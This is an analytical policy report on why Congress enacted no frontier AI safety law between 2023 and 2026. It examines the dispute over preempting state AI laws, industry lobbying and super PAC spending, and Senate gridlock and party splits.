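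Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a provision in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and that effect must be more than incidental to the provision's purpose. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably fail that test. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who opposed a "patchwork of 50 states", told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the House version of the clause could survive Senate procedure.

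In June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive broadband money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the condition to $500 million in new funds. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put states' shares of an older $42 billion broadband program at risk. The funding condition helped the clause under the Byrd rule but gave governors a new reason to oppose it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the clause.

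Cruz then needed to win over Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June the two agreed on a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. However, a state law would qualify only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of the laws Blackburn wanted to save. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy.

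Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

That count overstates the opposition to preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, the remaining supporters expected to lose and had little reason to go on record, and even Cruz voted to remove his own clause. Republicans held 53 seats, so only four of them had to join every Democrat to strip the clause. Still, the episode shows that preemption with nothing in return could not keep enough Republican votes for a majority, even when no filibuster was possible.

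### From the defense bill to the White House framework

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defense authorization act. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said leaders were considering adding an override to the bill, and Trump called for one federal standard. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats had more power over it than over the budget bill. Some Republicans also objected, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Scalise said in early December that leaders would look for another place for the proposal, and the final defense bill left it out.

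On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot override state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

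The order was in effect an attempt to push defenders of state laws toward a federal deal, which might look better to them if states faced lawsuits and lost money without one. It did not stop states from enacting new frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted its law the following year. The order also gave Democrats in Congress something else to oppose. Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal it, according to the Office of Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

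The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to override other state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their general powers over matters such as fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework still offered little beyond preemption to people who wanted binding duties on frontier developers.

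House Republican leaders promised the same day to turn the framework into law. In a joint statement, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and three committee chairs said they aimed to give innovators certainty, protect consumers and keep children safe online. They did not mention catastrophic risk. Two of the chairs, Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce and Brian Babin of Science, led the committees that would receive the FRONTIER Act four months later.

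### Trading an override for safety duties

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, was the first major attempt at the "both" outcome. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill with preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. She now saw the table's "no federal law" outcome as worse than she had before. In June she told reporters that she would not have started the work "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

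For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. According to the same document, the draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

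The override probably reached much further than the three frontier laws. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts had no direct precedent for it. Bullock argued that courts would look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a rule.

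The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. As written, the law regulates the company offering the chatbot, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock was unsure whether laws of this kind in Idaho and other states would survive. He thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law, including a ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

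This uncertainty drew in groups that had little interest in frontier AI. The draft offered safety advocates something in return for state frontier laws, but child safety groups would get nothing for the laws they might lose. Bullock called it politically senseless to override laws with strong constituencies in exchange for a bill that did not address their concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

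Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had also been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The House draft therefore included more regulation than the White House wanted and a wider override of state laws than many Democrats could accept.

The sponsors tried to fix the second problem by narrowing the override. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it regulated. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the new bill, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Bullock had predicted that most AI safety groups would accept or support a "one-to-one" exchange, in which federal rules replaced only the equivalent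 state rules. The reaction to the July bill fits his prediction, although most of the evidence comes from statements that Trahan's office collected.

Even so, the override was gone by December. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all set a federal minimum that states could exceed, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats had just won the midterm elections and had less reason to make concessions for a deal before January. But the bills had moved from combining safety duties with an override to imposing safety duties alone, the outcome that supporters of a national rule like least. Obernolte's absence from the revised bill is consistent with that, though he may have had other reasons.

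### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot practically train a separate version of a frontier model for each state, so it has to meet the strictest rule on every point. People in the other 49 states then live under rules they had no part in making. Two states could also make conflicting demands. This view has some Democratic support. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

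The argument about capacity is stronger. Its best advocate, Bullock, opposed the June draft's override, but he argues that severe risks from AI are largely a national security matter and that no state agency can match the federal government's staff, expertise and experience in writing technical rules. Illinois, for example, requires audits of frontier developers, but its law sets few qualifications for auditors beyond "demonstrated competence". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors will compete to be the least trouble to their clients, and the state has no clear power to write rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of weak ones.

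California's law has a similar gap. A company can comply by publishing a safety framework that covers every required topic but has almost no substance. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published a much vaguer framework than its competitors. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

This is a good argument for federal duties, but it does not by itself justify an override, because Congress could give the Commerce Department all these powers and leave state laws alone. The patchwork of state laws also barely extended to frontier safety. Most of the roughly 1,000 state bills dealt with other uses of AI, and Bullock describes the transparency rules in the three frontier laws as substantially identical. The remaining arguments for an override are that future state laws could diverge and that Republican leaders would not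 accept federal duties without one.

### The case against giving up state laws

Defenders of state AI laws point to Congress's record of inaction. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. A state legislature can respond to an unforeseen danger within a year or two. If federal law barred states from setting stricter rules, Congress would have to respond instead.

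The laws that states have not yet passed may matter more than the existing ones. Bullock expects the dangers of AI to become harder to deny as models improve, so states could pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. A three-year override would block those laws when they might be most useful. He also worried that the 2026 rules would become permanent. The three-year limit partly addresses that worry, but Congress could extend it, and developers would have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

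States also give Congress laws to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that are trying out different approaches to AI. The sponsors of the June draft, for example, took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress would have had no working model.

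Overriding state laws could also leave a period without rules, because a federal law can cancel state rules on the day it takes effect, while the duties it creates may depend on regulations that an agency has yet to write. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If his department were slow or uninterested, state rules could end long before the federal duties began.

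That risk is a serious obstacle to the trade, because defenders of state laws would give up those laws in exchange for federal rules that might never take effect. Sponsors can reduce the risk by delaying the override until the federal rules are in force, or by having it lapse if the agency misses a deadline. Either change makes the bill less valuable to the companies and members of Congress who most want the override.

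### Bills with no override

Bills that left state laws alone did no better, which suggests that the dispute over state laws was not what stopped safety duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill would not override state laws and has sponsors from both parties, yet it went more than a year without a markup. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, would protect employees of AI companies who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law. It would not override state laws either, and it had not become law by early December 2026.

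The dispute over state frontier laws cannot explain why the bills of 2023 and 2024 failed, because there were no such laws to override at the time. S. 3312 and the Romney bill both lapsed. So did S. 4178, which offered only voluntary standards and therefore had no duties to trade for an override.

The later failures are harder to interpret. Republican leaders had said publicly that they wanted a national framework, so a bill may have stalled because it did not override state laws. In that case, the dispute would explain why the Hawley-Blumenthal bill stalled, even though its text did not mention state laws.

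The FRONTIER Act helps separate these possibilities because it included an override. It went to committees whose chairs had promised in March to work on a national framework, but neither chair scheduled a markup. This evidence is imperfect because the bill had only about three months before the election and its override was much narrower than the one the White House had requested. But House leaders were also slow with bills that had little to do with state laws, such as most of those the Science Committee approved that summer.

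The evidence that the dispute blocked preemption is much stronger. Opponents removed the override from the budget bill in 2025 and kept it out of the defense bill that year, and by December 2026 Trahan had dropped it from her own bill. The dispute also made a safety law harder to pass from mid-2025 onward, because it split the groups that wanted one and took up much of the time Congress spent on AI. Yet by then each arrangement in the table had appeared in at least one proposal, and none had produced a law. Settling the dispute would have removed one obstacle, but a safety bill would still have needed a committee chair willing to schedule it.

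## Industry lobbying and election spending

Many critics of the technology industry think its money is the reason no committee chair scheduled a markup. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for Public Citizen, argues that a surge of AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The number of AI lobbyists did surge, but it is hard to connect the increase to what happened to particular bills. Companies can influence Congress by supplying information, by persuading the few people who control the agenda, and by spending on elections, and each method would leave different evidence.

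### How companies could stop or change a bill

Congressional offices have small staffs and cover many subjects, so lobbyists often supply them with explanations, objections and draft text. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called this a "legislative subsidy" in 2006. They argued that it mostly helps members who already agree with the lobbyist get more done. If companies shaped frontier AI bills this way, their wording should appear in the bills, or their drafts should leak. Such help would affect what the bills contain more than whether they pass.

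A company that wants to stop a bill can try to persuade the chair of the committee that received it, instead of most of Congress. The chair can leave the bill off the schedule without explaining why. The best evidence of such influence would be an account from the chair or the chair's staff. Without one, other evidence could be that bills companies accept advance while similar bills they oppose stall.

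Election money usually comes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. A super PAC can run ads that support its allies or attack its opponents. Its threats can also influence members it never attacks, if they see a colleague lose. If threats work this way, sponsors can be expected to drop or soften their bills after a well-funded campaign defeats a colleague. No large AI super PAC existed before August 2025, so this kind of spending cannot explain why the bills of 2023 and 2024 failed.

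### What the companies spent on lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic were minor lobbyists in 2023, when they spent about $500,000 between them. In 2025 they spent about $6 million. The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from disclosures compiled by Axios (2025) and by Issue One, a political reform group, in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2026 column adds quarterly figures from Fortune (2026), Tech Oversight and Issue One.

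| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 12.0 (narrower count) | 12.1 (narrower count) or 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 at most | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Google has two figures for 2024 because Axios counted $12.1 million, while Issue One's numbers for its parent company, Alphabet, imply about $14.9 million. The figures probably differ because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. Google's spending therefore rose less between 2023 and 2025 than it might appear from the row.

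Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and favors light regulation, spent $1.44 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to quarterly figures from Axios (2025). That was more than either OpenAI or Anthropic spent. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the firm raised its lobbying budget that year.

Spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026, when Congress was considering the strongest bills so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO counts more spending than Issue One does, so its totals do not fit in the table. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million.

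Many other organizations also began to lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. The number of clients that named at least one rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, used a different method and counted 458 companies lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The number of lobbyists also grew, from 2,210 in 2023 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

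Most of those lobbyists were probably not working on frontier safety, since hospitals, retailers and film companies also have views on AI. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of the corporate lobbying that Tanglis and O'Grady counted, although that category excludes Meta and Google. But companies and their trade groups made up 82% of all AI lobbying in 2025, measured by the number of lobbyists each client hired. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest.

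### Why the reports cannot settle the question

Federal lobbying reports do not divide spending by bill. A company that employs its own lobbyists reports one total each quarter for all its federal lobbying. It lists the subjects they worked on, often with bill numbers, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to name the members they met or disclose which side it took.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four AI bills, including S. 3312, the accountability bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024. The record does not show whether OpenAI wanted S. 3312 to pass. It also lists Tony Samp as one of the company's lobbyists and shows that he had been a senior policy adviser to Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who ran the AI forums. That connection probably helped OpenAI get lawmakers to listen, but it does not show what the company asked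 for or whether it succeeded.

Lobbying totals can also include spending by companies that support regulation. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic says it wants stronger federal rules, so adding its spending to that of companies that want fewer rules would overstate the opposition to regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This estimate measures AI lobbying better than the companies' totals do, but it covers every AI issue and both sides of each.

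### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million.

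In April 2026 the network itself announced a larger sum, more than $140 million raised with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the claim because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

The table shows four of the network's races. The first two were by far its most expensive.

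| Race | Whom the network backed or opposed | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Opposed Alex Bores | $8.2 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Backed Darline Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Backed Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost the general election to Don Davis (D) |
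| Texas House seat, Republican primary | Backed Chris Gober (R) | About $372,000 | Gober won the nomination |

Bores was a natural target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, one of the three state frontier laws. The network spent more against him than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

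Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may have kept one advocate of regulation out of Congress without putting an opponent of regulation in. It is also unclear whether the money decided the race. One critic pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future had not celebrated Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible.

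Other politicians could still have taken the race as a warning. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one of the super PACs' aims. Such a warning does not depend on voters caring about AI. The network's advertisement for Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026), but politicians could still see who had paid for it.

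The network did not go on to attack members of Congress. Citation Needed's figures show $8.2 million spent against Democrats, almost exactly the amount spent against Bores, and nothing against Republicans. No sitting sponsor of a frontier AI bill faced a comparable campaign. About $10 million went to general election races, mostly for safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

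Spending on safe seats can win the gratitude of future members, but it doesn't show that a super PAC can defeat anyone. Leading the Future modeled itself on the crypto industry's network, Fairshake. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate, but he won. White argues that much of these super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which such defeats reduce.

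Meta created its own committees, but they focused on state politics. It promised "tens of millions" for the American Technology Excellence Project, which would support state candidates, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker from June 2026, listed $45 million for that committee and $20 million for one in California, and described both as dormant. Two other Meta committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. The tracker put Meta's total spending at $1.9 million. This money had little direct bearing on Congress. If it prevented state laws, the companies would have less need for a federal law to override them.

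### Does money change what Congress does?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of the subject, suggests that outspending the other side is a weak advantage. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently, which produced a sample of 98 issues, from well-known disputes to obscure ones. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, measured the resources on each side, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

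The side with more money, members and lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. One reason is that lobbyists work in coalitions, and wealthy companies often oppose each other. Existing policy predicted the outcome much better. On most of the issues, policy had not changed after four years, so its defenders won.

The study's sample included only issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so it could miss proposals that nobody raised because they seemed hopeless. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying. If companies had shaped the law years before, their later success in keeping it would count as an advantage of existing policy rather than of money.

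Other researchers have found larger effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in 2016 in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew the members were donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, the donations must explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes or committee schedules.

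A 2009 study by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz examined a temporary tax cut that Congress passed in 2004 on profits American companies brought home from abroad. Companies that lobbied for it saved about $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure may overstate the return on lobbying, because the researchers chose a measure that had passed, and Congress might have passed it with less lobbying. A tax break also gives each company a clear benefit while few voters notice the cost. A frontier AI law is more visible, and the companies disagree about it.

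These results are compatible because lobbying can greatly reduce a bill's chance of enactment even when that chance is already low. The invented bill described earlier has a 0.7 chance of passing each of eight stages, and so about a 6% chance of enactment. If lobbying lowered the chance at every stage to 0.65, the bill's chance of enactment would fall to about 3%. That is a cut of almost half, but the bill would have failed about 94 times out of 100 without any lobbying. Karam Kang found a similar pattern in a 2016 study of energy legislation. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a measure passed, but so much money was at stake that the average return was more than 130%. Companies can therefore have good reason to lobby against bills that would probably have failed anyway.

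### The companies did not agree

Not all AI companies opposed a federal law. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A year later the company supported Senate legislation to authorize an AI Safety Institute, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position on licensing, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That autumn OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to the super PAC Leading the Future.

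Anthropic moved further from the rest of the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, and the company lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill containing the moratorium. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network that later supported Bores. WYSU (2026) reported that the nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards".

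Some members of Congress suspected that Anthropic wanted regulation to hold back its competitors, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Compliance costs can hold back smaller competitors, because a large company can spread them over more revenue. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduced this danger, since a small rival would have had fewer duties than Anthropic. The suspicion could still hurt a bill, because it gave members who disliked regulation a reason to distrust the one major developer asking for it.

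These divisions weaken the idea that a united industry blocked a safety law, but the two sides were not necessarily equal. Getting a law passed is harder than preventing one, because its supporters must succeed at every stage. Anthropic supported regulation in general, but not necessarily every bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated its own AI bill in Congress. The bill was confidential until Politico published it on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leak is unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer supplied Congress with draft text.

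Safety advocates criticized the bill as weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, the main one already before Congress. Unlike that act, the bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, so a developer could more easily have found an undemanding evaluator.

The two bills also differed on how the government could stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Court review could prevent officials from blocking models for political reasons or on poor evidence, but a dangerous model could remain in use while the government made its case.

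The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had paid for a campaign against weak federal preemption. The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The bill shows that a company can want a federal law and still try to limit what the law requires. There is little sign that the bill's text shaped the three main proposals at the end of 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws.

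### Did lobbying stop a federal frontier bill?

Well-documented cases of lobbying defeating an AI bill in Congress are scarce. Tanglis and O'Grady show that AI lobbying grew while Congress passed no major AI regulation, but they do not trace any bill's failure to a company's lobbying. Issue One argues that the industry's spending "paid off" and lists Trump's executive order against state AI laws among the largest victories, but Trump issued that order after Congress had refused to pass the same policy.

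The evidence of lobbying influence is stronger in a dispute over chip exports. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill. The measure would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia opposed it openly and spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying that year as in 2024. Negotiators left the measure out of the final bill, but White House officials had also opposed it, so its removal cannot be attributed to Nvidia alone.

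No frontier AI safety bill has a comparable history. In the clearest case of outside pressure changing one, sponsors of the June 2026 draft narrowed its preemption of state laws after consumer and safety groups attacked it. That change went against the companies that wanted broad preemption.

The fight over preempting state AI laws is the best test of the industry's power, because many of the largest companies and investors wanted preemption and Republican leaders supported it. They still failed to pass it twice in 2025, first in the budget bill and then in the defense bill. NOTUS attributed the defeats to opposition from both parties. By the second attempt, the super PAC Leading the Future was already raising money and promising to support candidates who favored a national framework.

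The same companies lost when they wanted Congress to pass preemption, while those that opposed safety duties got their way when Congress did nothing. Baumgartner and his colleagues would predict this pattern. It suggests that the companies benefited from how hard it is to pass any law, and that their money could not overcome that difficulty when they needed a law themselves. The comparison is imperfect because preemption also faced opposition from governors and state legislators, who have far more influence in Congress than AI safety groups do.

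If company opposition was the main obstacle, bills that companies supported should have done better than others. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the AI Safety Institute as OpenAI wanted, won committee approval in 2024, so company support may have helped a little. But S. 3312, which would have imposed binding duties, won approval at the same markup, and both bills then lapsed.

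The timing of the spending also gives little support to the lobbying explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic did very little lobbying in 2023, though Meta, Google and Microsoft already had large operations. As the AI developers spent more, members of Congress wrote more and stronger frontier AI bills, probably because companies spend more when they expect regulation. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of influence, since a company may lobby hardest when it is failing to persuade members.

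The November election results gave members less reason to fear AI super PACs. Voters rejected Graham, the candidate Leading the Future had spent the most to support in the general election, after Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Three strong proposals followed the election within about a month, too late in the Congress to show whether committee chairs had also become more willing to act.

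Lobbying could still have had an effect that the public record doesn't show. A chair who expects a long fight with large companies may decide, without being asked, not to schedule a markup. He might also make that decision because he sincerely dislikes regulation or because a party leader told him to. Disclosure reports don't show which reason applied, and the chairs who received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act have not publicly blamed the companies for the delay.

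## Party control, the 60-vote threshold and splits within the parties

Party conflict is the most familiar explanation for inaction in Congress. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate (cloture), so a minority party can block most bills. From 2023 to 2026, neither party could end debate alone. The table counts independent senators with the Democrats, whose caucus they joined, and gives the seats each party won at the preceding election.

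| Congress | Senate | Votes the majority needed from the other party for cloture | House | Votes the majority needed from the other party for a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th (2023 to 2024) | 51 D, 49 R | 9 | 222 R, 213 D | 68 |
| 119th (2025 to 2026) | 53 R, 47 D | 7 | 220 R, 215 D | 70 |

These figures assume that everyone votes and that the whole majority party supports the bill. In the 119th Congress, a strong safety bill was more likely to start with Democratic votes. Even if all 47 Senate Democrats backed it, it needed 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. The House requires a two-thirds vote to pass a bill only when it suspends the rules. Otherwise, Republicans could pass a bill without any Democrats, but they could lose only two of their own members if everyone voted.

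Democrats held the Senate and the White House in 2023 and 2024, while Republicans held the House. From January 2025, Republicans controlled all three. Divided control may therefore help explain why Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law in 2023 and 2024, but not why it enacted none after that.

### Two theories of gridlock

Polarization causes gridlock when the parties are too far apart for any bill to get enough votes, while agenda control causes it when leaders block a vote on a bill that might pass. Since the result is the same, telling them apart requires looking at where bills stop and who stops them.

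The political scientist Keith Krehbiel set out a theory of the first kind in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Applied to AI, the theory ranks the 100 senators from the one who wants the most regulation to the one who wants the least. A bill that adds regulation needs the first 60 senators, so it must satisfy the 60th. A bill that cuts regulation needs the last 60, so it must satisfy the 41st. If existing policy lies between what those two senators want, any change will lose one of them, so the policy stays as it is. The president's veto can widen this range. Party leaders have no special power in the theory, but polarization matters because it moves the 41st and 60th senators further apart.

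In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins gave leaders a much larger role. They argued that the majority party uses its control of the schedule to keep bills off the floor if most of its members oppose them, even when the rest could pass the bill with the minority party. As evidence, they found that the House rarely passed a bill that most of the majority party had voted against. The theory fits the House better than the Senate, where the majority leader has less control.

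Federal law put no binding safety duties on frontier developers, so existing policy was at the low-regulation end of Krehbiel's line. His theory predicts gridlock only if the 60th senator preferred no duties to every bill on offer. If that senator wanted even modest testing rules, a modest bill could have passed. Cox and McCubbins would instead expect bills that divided the Republicans to stop without a vote.

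### Splits within the parties

Frontier AI split both parties internally. Most of the main bills had sponsors from both parties: Hawley and Blumenthal on testing, Obernolte and Trahan on the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu and Moran on shutdown. Solender reported that in September 2026 Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Subramanyam were founding a caucus on small AI businesses, and that the caucus also planned to work on a federal framework. That month Trahan spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

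Some Republicans distrusted the AI companies. Hawley was the most visible of them (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025). In 2026 he planned a Senate investigation of OpenAI's role in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). He also argued in a newspaper article that the government should require tests of frontier models before release.

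Other Republicans distrusted regulation more. In September 2025 Cruz proposed what he called a "light-touch" framework. The only bill he published with it would have let AI companies apply for long waivers from federal rules, according to Roll Call. The two groups had already clashed over the moratorium on state AI laws. By the night before the vote to remove the moratorium, at least four Republicans publicly opposed it: Blackburn, Hawley, Susan Collins of Maine and Rand Paul of Kentucky (Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025)).

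Some Republicans took positions in between. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's description of AI dangers as a "hoax". He wanted the industry to write its own rules first. Congress could then put some of them into law.

Democrats disagreed mostly about whether to accept a compromise with Republicans. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed Trahan and Obernolte's draft the day they released it in June 2026. The commission's leaders, Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's override of state laws.

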